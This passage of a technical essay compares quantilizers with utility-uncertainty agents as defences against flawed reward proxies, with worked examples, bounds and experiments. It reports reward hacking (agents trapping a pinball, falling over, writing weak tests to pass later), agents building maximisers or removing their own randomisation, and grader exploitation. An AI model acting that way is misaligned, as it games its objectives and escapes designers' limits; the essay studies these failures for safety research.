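As an example of this worst case, suppose that at each of ten steps D has a 10% chance of taking an action that is harmless alone but causes a disaster if taken all ten times. Under D, the disaster happens once in ten billion attempts. If U ranks that action highest at every step, the agent causes the disaster every time. MIRI similarly reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

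To keep the overall factor at 10 over ten steps, the designer would have to set q to 0.79 at each step, which discards only the worst-scoring 21% of behaviour. The bound weakens much less if the harm from each step depends only on that step's action. Each step's expected harm then rises at most tenfold, and so does the total. Disasters that require a combination of steps break this assumption.

The alternative is to quantilize whole plans. In the example, a 0.1-quantilizer over complete ten-step plans would cause the disaster at most once in a billion attempts. The agent can still act one step at a time if it chooses its first action a with probability

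D(a) × P(the plan ends up in the top fraction q, given a)/q

and then repeats the calculation with the earlier steps fixed. If D makes an opening move 30% of the time, and 20% of the plans that follow it are in the top tenth, the agent makes that move with probability 0.3 × 0.2/0.1 = 0.6. The hard part is estimating the 20%, because the agent has to predict how D would continue and how U would score the result. When the environment is small enough to list every state, a polynomial-time algorithm can compute a policy of this kind, so the planning is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

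### When imitation or argmax is safer

Carey examines the effects of different limits on V − U, the hidden part of the utility. In each case, the designer knows that U overestimates V by at most k on average under D.

| Known limit on the hidden part, V − U | Rule with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It cannot be very positive | Quantilizer |
| It cannot be very negative | Argmax or imitation, depending on the numbers |
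| None | Imitation |

In the middle case, argmax guarantees the highest score minus the largest possible overrating, and imitation guarantees the average score minus k. Suppose the highest score is 10, the average is 4 and k is 1. If U overrates V by at most 5, argmax guarantees 5 and imitation guarantees 3. If the limit is 8, argmax guarantees only 2. A quantilizer never has the best guarantee here, because every action it keeps could be overrated by the full amount, while an action it discards might have an enormous hidden benefit that offsets this overrating in the average under D.

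If hidden costs and benefits have no limit, any departure from D can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose D takes two actions equally often, and an agent changes the split to 60:40. Suppose also that the first action has a hidden cost of M and the second a hidden benefit of M, where M can be as large as we like. These cancel under D, but under the new split the agent loses 0.2M on average.

This objection is serious for an agent with wide-ranging effects, because ordinary human behaviour might do great good in ways that no proxy measures. But the result depends on letting hidden benefits cancel hidden costs in the average. If the designer can bound the average size of the error, E_D|U − V| ≤ k, Taylor's argument applies to that size, and a quantilizer guarantees an expected true utility of at least E_Q[U] − k/q, even though the errors can be positive or negative.

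### Tests on three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a flawed proxy.

| Game | True utility (V) | Proxy (U) | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Lose 1 point per time step | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Hopper | Time survived plus distance travelled | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
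| Video Pinball | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers | Score | Trapped the ball |

Human players supplied the base distribution, with 901 recorded attempts at Mountain Car, 3,835 at Hopper and 380 at Video Pinball. To approximate a quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by U and trained a neural network to imitate those in the top fraction q, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared this network with one that imitated all the attempts and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximised U.

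The quantilizers got a higher V than the optimisers in all three games. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but imitation was one of the baselines.

In theory, Video Pinball should have shown the best result, because it is the only game where U never underestimates V. But lowering q there produced no clear trend, even in U. The trained networks therefore probably failed to reproduce the high-scoring play they were supposed to imitate, so the result is weak evidence about the theorem. A lack of data may partly explain this failure, since the top 1% of 380 games is about four games, compared with about 38 attempts in Hopper.

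### Corrupted rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that observes a false reward in some states, such as a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower. The paper's quantilising agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Unlike Taylor's, it uses a fixed reward threshold and gives every state that meets it an equal chance.

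Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most a fraction f of the states are corrupt, and high rewards are common enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states pay δ or more. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most f/(1 − δ). Otherwise the agent gets at least δ, so its average true reward is at least

δ × (1 − f/(1 − δ))

This bound is highest at δ = 1 − √f, where it equals (1 − √f)². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent gets at least 0.94, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can get almost nothing under the same conditions. Everitt and colleagues explain that randomising helps because the corrupt states tend to be those the agent prefers. If the corrupt states were random, randomising would not help.

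The agent also has to randomise over states rather than actions. In one example, a single action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt one that appears slightly better. With 100 actions, an agent that picks an action at random reaches the corrupt state 99% of the time, while one that picks between the two states at random reaches it half the time. Common ways of adding randomness to reinforcement learning, such as occasionally taking a random action, therefore don't provide the same protection.

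Their experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and most of the other tiles were worth 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each, and the average an agent would get by choosing evenly among the corrupt tile and the goal tiles.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
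|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the agent did about as well as an even choice would, but it did far worse with one goal tile and a high threshold. The sampling rule alone can't explain that worse result. The bound doesn't apply to this grid because high rewards are too rare.

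Agents that cannot stay in one place need a more complicated rule. Sampling from high-scoring policies would not be enough, because thousands of them could get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the sampled policies to draw their reward from separate sets of states. They acknowledge that the resulting agent needs too much data and computation to build.

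### Drawing samples from a model

Approximating a quantilizer is much easier for a language model that answers a prompt once, because the model itself can serve as D. A designer can draw 1,000 responses, rank them by U and return a random one of the top 100. Each draw has at most a 1/100 chance of being returned, so over 1,000 draws any given answer is at most 10 times as likely to be returned as under D. Taylor's bound for q = 0.1 therefore holds exactly, even though the sample only approximates the true top tenth. Because each response is a whole plan, the bound also does not weaken with each word.

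Best-of-n can return an answer a only if a is among its n draws, which has a probability of at most n × D(a). Taylor's bound therefore also applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q. But best-of-n has a lower average U than a quantilizer with the same limit. With normally distributed scores, the best of 10 averages 1.54, compared with 1.75 for a 0.1-quantilizer, because 35% of the time none of the 10 draws is in the top tenth.

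Raising n in best-of-n improves the search but also loosens the bound. With a quantilizer, a designer can draw more samples and keep q fixed, so the bound stays the same.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* covers two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n samples at random, with higher-scoring samples more likely to be picked, so the same limit of n applies. Best-of-Poisson sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, then returns the highest-scoring sample. Its limit is μ + 1, the average number of samples.

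The paper also proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, that uses measurements of V to find the n at which average V stops rising. Suppose V equals an answer's percentile by U, as a number from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. Best-of-n then has an average V of

n/(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

The expected true reward from best-of-n peaks at 0.62 when n = 4 and falls to 0.07 by n = 50. The best quantilizer, with q near 0.31, gets 0.69. In an experiment where the proxy was wrong about the top 5% of 60,000 responses to one prompt, soft best-of-n with tuned randomness gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached around 50.

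HedgeTune needs a sample of true values, which its designers suggest getting from a stronger model or a more expensive reward model. It also tunes n for the average true value, so very rare disasters would rarely influence its choice. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance per response has only about a 1.3% chance of appearing among 12,600 responses, the number per prompt in the main experiments. The chance of selecting such a response is still at most n times its base rate.

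### KL penalties and limits on the ratio

The KL penalty used in RLHF also keeps an agent near D, but it limits the average of log(Q(a)/D(a)) under the agent's own choices. A few actions can still become enormously more likely. A 0.01-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6, and causes a one-in-a-million disaster at most 0.01% of the time. Another policy with the same divergence could cause it 38% of the time. (Heavy-tailed rewards exploit this weakness, as described earlier.)

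A KL penalty does have a guarantee of its own, under a stronger assumption about the hidden cost. For a penalty of weight λ, a standard inequality gives

E_Q[c] ≤ λ × KL + λ ln E_D[exp(c/λ)]

The last term is small only if very costly actions are extraordinarily rare under D. An action with a cost of 100 and a one-in-a-billion chance under D adds only 0.0000001 to the average cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer raises that to at most 0.00001. But with λ = 1, exp(100) is so large that the last term comes to about 79, which makes the KL guarantee useless.

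If U has a range of R, the KL-penalised policy can make an action at most exp(R/λ) times as likely as it is under the base policy. For R = 1 and λ = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000. Converting scores to percentiles lowers it to about 10, because no action can then have an exceptional score. Best-of-Poisson closely approximates the resulting policy. At the same average percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base policy is at most 0.007 higher.

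Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared difference between Q(a)/D(a) and 1. The resulting policy is

Q(a) = D(a) × max(0, (U(a) − t)/β)

The threshold t makes the probabilities sum to one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Like a quantilizer, this policy discards actions that score below t, but above t the probability rises linearly with U. If scores run from 0 to R, no action becomes more than about R/β times as likely, so Taylor's guarantee still holds, with q roughly β/R.

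Huang and colleagues measure the reward model's error as ε, the square root of its mean squared error under D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under a new policy is at most ε times the square root of E_D[(Q/D)²], which gives a bound of ε/√q for a quantilizer. With ε = 0.01 and q = 0.01, this bound is 0.1, while Taylor's could be as high as 1 for an average error of 0.01. Taylor's bound is tighter for rare disasters. If an error of size 1 has a one-in-a-million chance under D, then with the same q the squared-error bound is 0.01 and Taylor's is 0.0001.

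They prove that in the worst case, the loss from best-of-n grows with the square root of n. Even with the best choice of n, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), while their method achieves order ε, which they show is the best possible. For ε = 0.001 these are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. To sample from their policy, they draw one batch of responses to estimate t, then go through a second batch and accept each response with probability proportional to its weight. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of their method levelled off. The ideal β depends on ε and on how well D covers good answers, and a designer usually knows neither.

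| Method | Most it can multiply an action's probability by | Keeps Taylor's bound? |
|---|---|---|
| q-quantilizer | 1/q | Yes |
| Random pick from the top r of N draws | N/r | Yes |
| Best-of-n, soft best-of-n | n | Yes, but more loosely as n grows |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ + 1 | Yes |
| Chi-squared penalty | About R/β | Yes |
| KL penalty | exp(R/λ) | Only if U has a limited range, and often loosely |
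| Argmax | No limit | No |

### Choosing q

Armstrong describes three ways a quantilizer can fail. If q is too large, the agent takes too many mediocre actions. If q is too small, the agent keeps only actions with a high hidden cost. In the example where the top 5% of actions are worthless, average V is 0.45 at q = 1 and zero at q = 0.05. The third failure occurs when a high U always requires a high cost, so every q below 1 lowers V. Armstrong sees this as a sign of a terrible proxy. Taylor's bound still limits the damage from such a proxy but doesn't make it useful.

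He also suggests choosing at random among actions whose scores are within some percentage of the maximum. That would exclude mediocre actions, but the remaining ones might have almost no probability under D, so the bound would no longer hold. Separately, he suggests making sure that a safe, high-scoring plan exists. A designer could ask for one paperclip, cap the utility at one and leave the necessary machinery within the agent's reach. Many similar safe plans would then probably score well too.

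Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, proposes a way to choose q from test data. A designer can test a proxy on actions drawn from D, but argmax then selects actions unlike any in the test. Selecting from the top fraction q limits this distribution shift, because the average of any non-negative measure of error can be at most 1/q times its average in the test. If the average test error is 0.002 and the designer can tolerate 0.1, q can be as low as 0.02, and a proxy with a lower test error would permit a smaller q.

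In Gillen's full version, the agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and a limit on how badly that distribution predicts V under D. Gillen then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value. This policy is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also leaves out the very top of the ranking, where the estimates are too noisy.

The argument depends on how well the test measures V. If human judges reward a spurious feature, the measured error will be too low and so will q. Rare disasters are also hard to rule out by testing. If 10,000 sampled actions include no disaster, the designer can be 95% confident only that the disaster rate under D is below about 0.03%. At q = 0.01, the bound on the agent's disaster rate is then about 3%.

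### What the base distribution allows

One critic argues that quantilizers are equivalent to a familiar and unsatisfactory proposal, an optimiser with a restricted output. If a fixed list of strategies is sampled at random from D and is a few times 1/q entries long, it will very probably include one in the top fraction q, whose position takes about log₂(1/q) bits to specify. An optimiser allowed that many bits, plus a constant, can therefore score as highly as the quantilizer. For q = 0.001, log₂(1/q) is about 10 bits. Conversely, if D favours strategies with short descriptions, the best strategy of a given length has a substantial probability under D, so a quantilizer with a small enough q will score as highly as an optimiser limited to that length.

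The argument shows that the two agents can reach similar values of U, but not that they carry the same risk, because Taylor's bound limits how often the quantilizer takes each action compared with D. The second half of the argument also requires a D made up of short computer programs. A short program can start a powerful optimiser, so a quantilizer based on such a D could well do the same. If D is human behaviour, a strategy may be easy to describe even though people almost never follow it.

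The same point matters for another objection, that an agent looking for a good enough result might build a maximiser to get it. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under D. If people delegate this way once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. The protection would be weaker if D were drawn from programmers who routinely write optimisers.

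MIRI acknowledges that quantilization depends strongly on the base distribution D, and that it works poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. GreaterWrong describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. That description seems too pessimistic for single responses from a language model, where ranking a thousand samples is enough. It is fairer for an agent that acts over many steps, because the agent would have to predict the outcomes of about a hundred complete plans to find one in the top 1%.

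## The two remedies compared on one problem

Suppose the base distribution D is uniform over 1,000 actions, each with a proxy score U and a true value V. Nine hundred are plain, with U and V both at 1. Ninety-nine are good, with both at 5. The remaining action is suspect, with U at 20 but V at −100.

Argmax takes the suspect action and gets −100. Imitating D averages about 1.3. A 0.1-quantilizer picks uniformly at random from the top 100 actions, which are the suspect one and the 99 good ones, so it averages (99 × 5 − 100)/100 = 3.95.

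An agent that is uncertain about V needs a belief about the suspect score. Suppose it trusts every other score, but thinks the suspect action is really worth −100 with probability p. The posterior mean for that action is 20(1 − p) − 100p, or 20 − 120p. If p exceeds 12.5%, this is below 5, so the agent takes a good action and gets 5. Otherwise it takes the suspect action and gets −100, as argmax does.

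Pessimistic scores reject the suspect action at lower levels of doubt. A 95% lower bound rejects it once p exceeds 5%, and the mean minus one standard deviation rejects it once p exceeds about 1.3%. A worst-case score rejects it at any p above zero.

The table gives the average true value under each rule in four versions of the problem. In the second version, the suspect action's true value is 20. The third has 50 suspect actions worth −100 and only 50 good ones. The fourth replaces one plain action in the original with an action that has a U of 6 and a V of −100, and the uncertain agent doesn't doubt the U score.

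| Rule | Original | Suspect worth 20 | 50 bad suspects | Undoubted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argmax | −100 | 20 | −100 | −100 |
| Imitation of D | 1.3 | 1.4 | −3.9 | 1.2 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 3.95 | 5.15 | −47.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | −5.5 | 6.5 | −100 | −16 |
| Best of 10 | 2.6 | 3.8 | −38.5 | 1.5 |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | 0.9 | 1.7 | −24.6 | 0.8 |
| Highest posterior mean, p = 5% | −100 | 20 | −100 | −100 |
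| Highest posterior mean, p = 25% | 5 | 5 | 5 | −100 |
| Best worst case, any p above 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −100 |
| 0.1-quantilizer ranked by posterior mean, p = 25% | 4.96 | 4.96 | 3.0 | 3.95 |

No rule is best in every column. The agent with a p of 25% does well when its doubt covers all the bad actions, however many there are, but fails completely if even one is left out. The quantilizer works without information about where the errors are, as long as bad actions are rare. With 50 bad suspects, half of its top 100 actions are disasters.

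The averages don't show how often the disasters happen. In the original problem, the 0.1-quantilizer takes the suspect action 1% of the time, so over 100 decisions it has a 63% chance of taking it at least once. If −100 represents something irreversible, an average of 3.95 is a weak reason to accept that risk.

In the original problem, a KL penalty of any strength does worse than imitation. The policy multiplies each action's probability by exp(U/λ), so the suspect action's very high score raises its probability far more than a good action's score does. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so a score of 20 has no more effect than a score of 5.01.

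If the agent's p is correct, the quantilizer cannot beat it. Suppose the true probability that the suspect action is bad is 50%. An agent that knows this gets 5, and the quantilizer averages 4.55. But if the agent believes the probability is 5%, it takes the suspect action and averages −40. Quantilizing therefore limits the loss from a wrong belief, but here it gives up an average of 0.45 when the belief is correct.

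The uncertain agent benefits more from being able to ask. With a p of 25%, it expects 5 without asking. If it can first learn whether the suspect score is right, it expects 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 5 = 16.25, so it would give up as much as 11.25 for the answer. An ordinary quantilizer has no probabilities over V, so it can't calculate what an answer is worth.

### The hypotheses behind a quantilizer

We can nevertheless derive the quantilizer from a kind of uncertainty about utility. Suppose the agent believes only that V = U − c, where the hidden cost c is never negative and averages at most k under D. The agent considers every such c possible, assigns them no probabilities, and looks for the policy whose average V is highest in the worst case.

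Taylor's optimality theorem implies that this policy is a quantilizer. A second proof, which starts with an imaginary adversary's choice of c, also shows what the agent is guarding against.

1. Let the adversary cut every score above some level L down to L, so that c(a) = max(0, U(a) − L). Choose L so that these cuts average exactly k under D.
2. No action is now worth more than L, so no policy can guarantee more than L.
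3. Let q be the probability under D of an action that scores above L, and let Q be the quantilizer that samples from those actions. The average cut under D is q × (E_Q[U] − L). Setting this equal to k and rearranging gives E_Q[U] − k/q = L.
4. The left-hand side is Taylor's guarantee, so this quantilizer gets at least L whatever the adversary does, and no policy can guarantee more.

In the original problem, the suspect action has a hidden cost of 120, so k is 120/1,000 = 0.12. The level L must satisfy 0.001(20 − L) + 0.099(5 − L) = 0.12, which gives L = 3.95 and q = 0.1. The adversary lowers the value of the suspect action by 16.05 and that of each good action by 1.05, so the agent in effect prepares for a world where no action is worth more than 3.95.

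A designer who knew k but had no idea which action was bad would therefore choose a q of 0.1. A rough value of k would be enough, because the same q gives the best guarantee for any k between 0.015 and 0.415. Argmax gives the best guarantee below that range, and imitation does above it. The lower limit corresponds to the uncertain agent's threshold, because a 12.5% chance of losing 120 on one action in a thousand adds 0.015 to the average loss.

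With 50 bad suspects, k is 6. The calculation then gives a q of 1, which guarantees only −3.85, so an agent that could do nothing, at a known value of 0, should do that instead. The −47.5 in the table comes from keeping a q that suited a much smaller k.

So quantilization is a form of utility uncertainty, with a very broad set of hypotheses and a worst-case rule. The worst-case rule is essential, because an agent that averaged over similar hypotheses would take the suspect action. If it believed that a loss of 120 was equally likely to fall on any of the 1,000 actions, every action would lose 0.12 on average and the ranking would stay the same.

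Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, makes the general argument in *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* that putting a probability distribution over utility functions only moves the problem, because someone must then specify the distribution correctly. He thinks over-optimising a wrong distribution is about as likely as over-optimising a wrong utility function, and that the designer gains no new formal guarantee. Assuming an adversary with limited power to deceive the agent about its utility does give a guarantee, because the result holds for everything the adversary could do.

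His argument is right about guarantees but too strong about likelihood. In the original problem, an agent gets the best available safe result for any p from 12.5% to 100%, so its distribution can be badly wrong and still help. But its doubt has to be about the right action, as the fourth version shows.

### Infrafunctions and the case for randomising

A standard objection to any agent that randomises, including a quantilizer, is that it would stop randomising once it was capable of rewriting itself. An ordinary utility function values a random mixture of actions at the average of their values, so no mixture can be worth more than its best component. The agent would therefore have a reason to remove the randomness and always take the best action.

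The objection doesn't apply to an agent that plans for the worst case. In the original problem, with k at 0.12, the adversary can put the whole cost of 120 on any action the agent is certain to take. The worst case is −100 for the suspect action, −115 for a good one and −119 for a plain one. A random choice among the top 100 guarantees 3.95, so the agent would make its guarantee worse by removing the randomness.

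Infrafunctions generalise this idea. An infrafunction is a set of utility functions, and the agent scores each option by the function in the set that rates it lowest. An infrafunction can also be defined as a concave rule for scoring probability distributions over actions, where concave means that a mixture of distributions scores at least as high as the average of its parts' scores. The two definitions are equivalent under fairly mild conditions.

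Jessica Taylor and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, had already worked out the case that gives quantilizers. The more general result covers every V that satisfies

(E_D[|U − V|ᵐ])^(1/m) ≤ ε

where m is 1 or more and sets how heavily large errors count. The policy with the best worst case has the form

Q(a) ∝ D(a) × max(0, U(a) − b)^(m − 1)

for some threshold b. As m approaches 1, the policy becomes a quantilizer, because every action above the threshold is multiplied by the same factor. With m = 2, the factor rises in proportion to the score above the threshold, as it does in the policy that Huang and colleagues derived from a chi-squared penalty. As m grows without limit, the policy approaches argmax over the actions that D can produce.

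A higher m rules out large errors more firmly, so the agent can trust high scores more. That trust can hurt performance if a large error exists anyway. In the original problem, the root-mean-square error is about 3.8. With m = 2 and ε set to exactly this value, the best policy takes the suspect action about six times as often as D does and averages 1.17, slightly less than imitation.

KL penalties have a similar interpretation. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising reward minus a KL penalty is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who changes the rewards within a limited set. If Δ(a) is the amount by which the adversary lowers the score of action a, then for a penalty of weight λ the set is

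E_D[exp(Δ(a)/λ)] ≤ 1

The adversary can lower some scores only by raising others. It does the most damage against the best policy by making every action equally good. With λ = 10 in the original problem, all 1,000 actions would then be worth about 1.53.

This explains the poor result for the KL penalty in the table. The true V lowers one score by 120 and raises none, so it lies outside the set for every λ. The guarantee that Brekelmans and colleagues describe therefore does not cover it. The previous section's bound for KL penalties still applies but is very loose here.

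An agent using infrafunctions needs a bound on the error under D, but the theory doesn't include a method for obtaining one. One critic argues that most of the benefit comes from this bound. If it covers whole plans, it can hold only if plans to build a harmful optimiser are already very rare under D, and in that case an ordinary quantilizer would be stable too. But a simple distribution over plans may not separate plans that build optimisers from plans that don't, so plans that build one could make up most of the top-ranked plans.

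Acting consistently over time is also difficult. After each observation, an agent with an infrafunction must consider how well it would have scored under each candidate utility function in situations that never arose. A function under which it scores well in those situations needs less attention in the present one. Tracking this could require enormous computation. If the utility functions evaluate the whole history of the world instead of the agent's own behaviour, the agent may also have a dangerous incentive to stop people from making the world unfamiliar, because unfamiliar worlds have poor worst cases.

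### What a designer has to supply

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The apple is very likely to be fine, even though nobody has vouched for it in particular. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from, and warns that a designer can keep turning up the quantilizer's setting and see apparent improvement until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly.

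The original problem shows this failure. As q falls from 1 to 0.1, average U rises from 1.4 to 5.15 and average V rises from 1.3 to 3.95. At a q of 0.01, average U rises further to 6.5, but average V drops to −5.5. A designer who watched only U would see steady progress. Demski makes the same complaint, that quantilization comes with no clear guidance on how far q can safely be lowered.

Knowing that k is about 0.12 would supply that guidance. One reader of *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* doubts that such knowledge is easier to get, and expects the right class of adversaries to be about as hard to describe as the right class of utility functions. This is a fair reply to the claim that utility uncertainty merely moves the problem, because quantilization moves it too, to D and k. But the two remedies need different information, and a designer may have one kind without the other.

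| | Uncertainty about V | Quantilization |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer supplies | Candidate utility functions that include V or something close to it, with probabilities and a common scale | A base distribution D and a limit on its average hidden cost |
| What can remain unknown | How safe ordinary behaviour is | Which actions have wrong scores |
| Effect of new evidence about V | It can change the choice, and the agent may have a reason to seek it | None, unless the designer revises U, q or D |
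| Effect of a wider search | More chances to find an error the agent doesn't doubt | The bound stays the same, and D limits the gain |
| Typical failure | Confidence in a wrong score | Bad actions that are common under D, or a q that is too small |

For pessimistic agents, the probabilities matter less, and a strict worst-case agent needs only the list of candidates.

The two remedies also differ in how much checking they require. Suppose a designer can find out the true value of any single action. If the designer samples from D, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding the one bad action in 1,000. The designer could instead check the highest-scoring action and find the problem at once. This gives the uncertainty remedy a practical advantage whenever the designer can measure V on request. If an action's harm appears only after the agent has taken it, the designer can't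 make that check, but past human behaviour may still show that disasters are rare under D.

D must also cover what the agent will do. Human behaviour is a natural choice of D for tasks that people already perform, but for tasks that nobody has performed, somebody has to construct D. Estimating its hidden cost may then require running the behaviour whose safety is in doubt.

### What happens as the agent becomes more capable

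A more capable agent can search more widely, which makes Yudkowsky's warning that optimisation will find any flaw in the remedy more pressing. Suppose each new action has a 0.1% chance of carrying a harmful error that the agent doesn't doubt, and that such errors push an action to the top of the ranking. If the errors are independent, an agent that maximises its corrected score picks a harmful action 9.5% of the time with 100 new actions, 63% with 1,000 and nearly always with 10,000.

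The limit on how often a quantilizer takes harmful actions doesn't depend on how many actions it considers. If 0.1% of actions drawn from D are harmful, a 0.1-quantilizer takes a harmful action at most 1% of the time, even if the errors are in exactly the actions its search considers first. A mistake about D or k can still do great harm, but the quantilizer does not search for such mistakes. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies most strongly to an agent that maximises a corrected score, whether that is a posterior mean or a pessimistic bound.

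However, the same bound means that a quantilizer can take a rare but excellent action only occasionally, while an agent that rightly trusts the action's score takes it every time. A quantilizer whose D is based on human behaviour therefore loses more and more value as agents become capable of things people rarely or never do.

D may also become less safe as AI systems become more capable. A quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximiser only as long as doing so is very rare under D, and Demski doubts that it will stay rare. At present, building a superintelligent machine is far from the easiest way to get anything done. But in a world that already contains very intelligent quantilizers, he argues, the tools would be readily available, and a quantilizer could build a maximiser simply by changing its own setting to optimise harder.

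*Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds a successor. The worst-case derivation partly answers this objection, because an agent that holds the beliefs assumed there does have a reason to continue. However, adding random selection to an ordinary maximiser does not give it those beliefs.

Capability affects the uncertainty remedy in the opposite way. A better reasoner learns more about V from the same evidence, which helps if its hypotheses include V. But if its formal target is wrong, learning removes the doubt that had kept it cautious, as Yudkowsky's distinction between U, T and V makes clear.

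Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the design that both remedies try to repair. In many proposals, one part of a system suggests plans and another, the grader, scores them. Turner argues that an agent that aims to find the plan with the highest grade is searching for inputs that fool the grader. This happens even without tampering, since the grader can be a mathematical function inside the agent. He thinks such designs are doomed because no grader will withstand a superintelligent search.

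He illustrates the difference with two children whose mother wants them to work hard and behave well. One child cares about doing these things, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour. At first they act alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates any plan that involves being near him slightly higher. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to raise the rating. He begins to spend time near the gym, and as he grows cleverer he finds stranger ways to raise it.

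Turner notes that simpler goals don't seem to make the problem easier. A grader for making diamonds, petting dogs or playing noughts and crosses would be open to the same exploitation, so he doesn't think the complexity of human values is the main obstacle. He is also unconvinced by quantilization. He asks what the base distribution and threshold would be, and whether any threshold would select mostly good plans if that distribution were uniform over all possible plans.

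Turner's criticism applies strongly to the uncertain agent in the table, whose posterior mean is a better grader but still a grader. It applies less to a quantilizer with a sensible D, which does little searching for actions that fool the grader. He proposes instead using a grader during training to produce an agent that cares about the goal itself. Such an agent would not search for inputs that fool a grader when it acts, but training on a flawed score also selects for error, as the experiments with reward models showed. Turner explicitly limits his argument to how a trained agent makes decisions, so it does not settle how to train one that cares about the right thing.

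### Google DeepMind's classification

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts relatives of both remedies under one heading, "limited optimization". The aim is to prevent harm from a flawed reward even when overseers can't detect the bad behaviour during training. It lists three ways to do this:

- **Limited amount of optimisation:** satisficers take the first action above some threshold, and quantilizers choose at random from the top of the ranking.
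- **Limited certainty:** the agent uses a robust criterion, such as minimax regret, that keeps it from being overconfident about the world.
- **Limited planning horizon:** training ignores outcomes beyond a short period, so the agent has no incentive to learn long plans for exploiting the reward.

According to the document, the benefits of quantilizers probably won't justify their drawbacks, because they restrict all of an agent's planning and execution equally. It says the purest forms of limited certainty would probably have significant drawbacks too, but researchers may be able to reduce these while keeping the safety benefits. It separately describes agents that are uncertain about their goal and learn it from people as a possible way to get some of the benefits of corrigibility (cooperation with correction by developers or users).

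The objection that quantilizing gives up value is reasonable, but how much it gives up depends on the task. In the original problem, the 0.1-quantilizer gives up 1.05 compared with the best choice. If the suspect action is really worth 20, the quantilizer gives up 14.85.

Limited certainty does not always make an agent cautious either. Regret is the difference between what the agent gets and the most it could have got under the utility function that turns out to be correct. In the original problem, the suspect action risks a regret of 105, and a good action risks 15. If the agent can randomise, it minimises its largest expected regret by taking the suspect action 12.5% of the time. Its expected utility is then about −8.1 if that action is bad. With the same two candidate utility functions, an agent that maximises its worst-case value never takes the suspect action. Minimax regret counts a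 missed opportunity as a loss, so it is a poor choice where one kind of error is far worse than the other.

According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, researchers had not tested most of these designs in frontier systems. The exception was short-horizon training combined with an overseer's approval of the agent's plans. In a coding task, this prevented an agent from writing weak tests that it could easily pass later. The overseer didn't have to notice the planned exploit, because weak tests looked less useful than thorough ones.

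### Evidence on the two together

No published experiment appears to have tested a quantilizer and an agent with explicit uncertainty about V on the same task. Carey compared quantilizers with imitation and with optimisers that treated the proxy as correct. The Lavaland experiments compared robots that were uncertain about the true reward with one that treated its given reward as correct. Because the tasks differed, these results can't show which remedy works better.

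Everitt and colleagues provide the closest comparison, but it is mathematical. Their experiments tested Q-learning, a softmax agent (which favours high-scoring actions without always taking the highest) and a quantilising agent. Their theory also covers a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward.

They prove that this Bayesian agent can fail almost completely under assumptions that protect a quantilising agent. The assumptions are that the agent can reach every state and stay there, that high rewards are common, and that at most two states are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles in the state that looks best given its prior. But the same observations could have come from an environment where that state has the lowest possible true reward and another state has the highest. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so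 it behaves the same in both.

With 1,000 states that could be corrupt, the Bayesian agent's true reward in the worst environment falls to 0.001 per step in the long run, out of a possible 1. The bound given earlier guarantees the quantilising agent about 0.91. This comparison favours the quantilising agent because it measures only the worst environment. If environments occurred as often as the Bayesian agent's prior implied, no other agent would do better on average.

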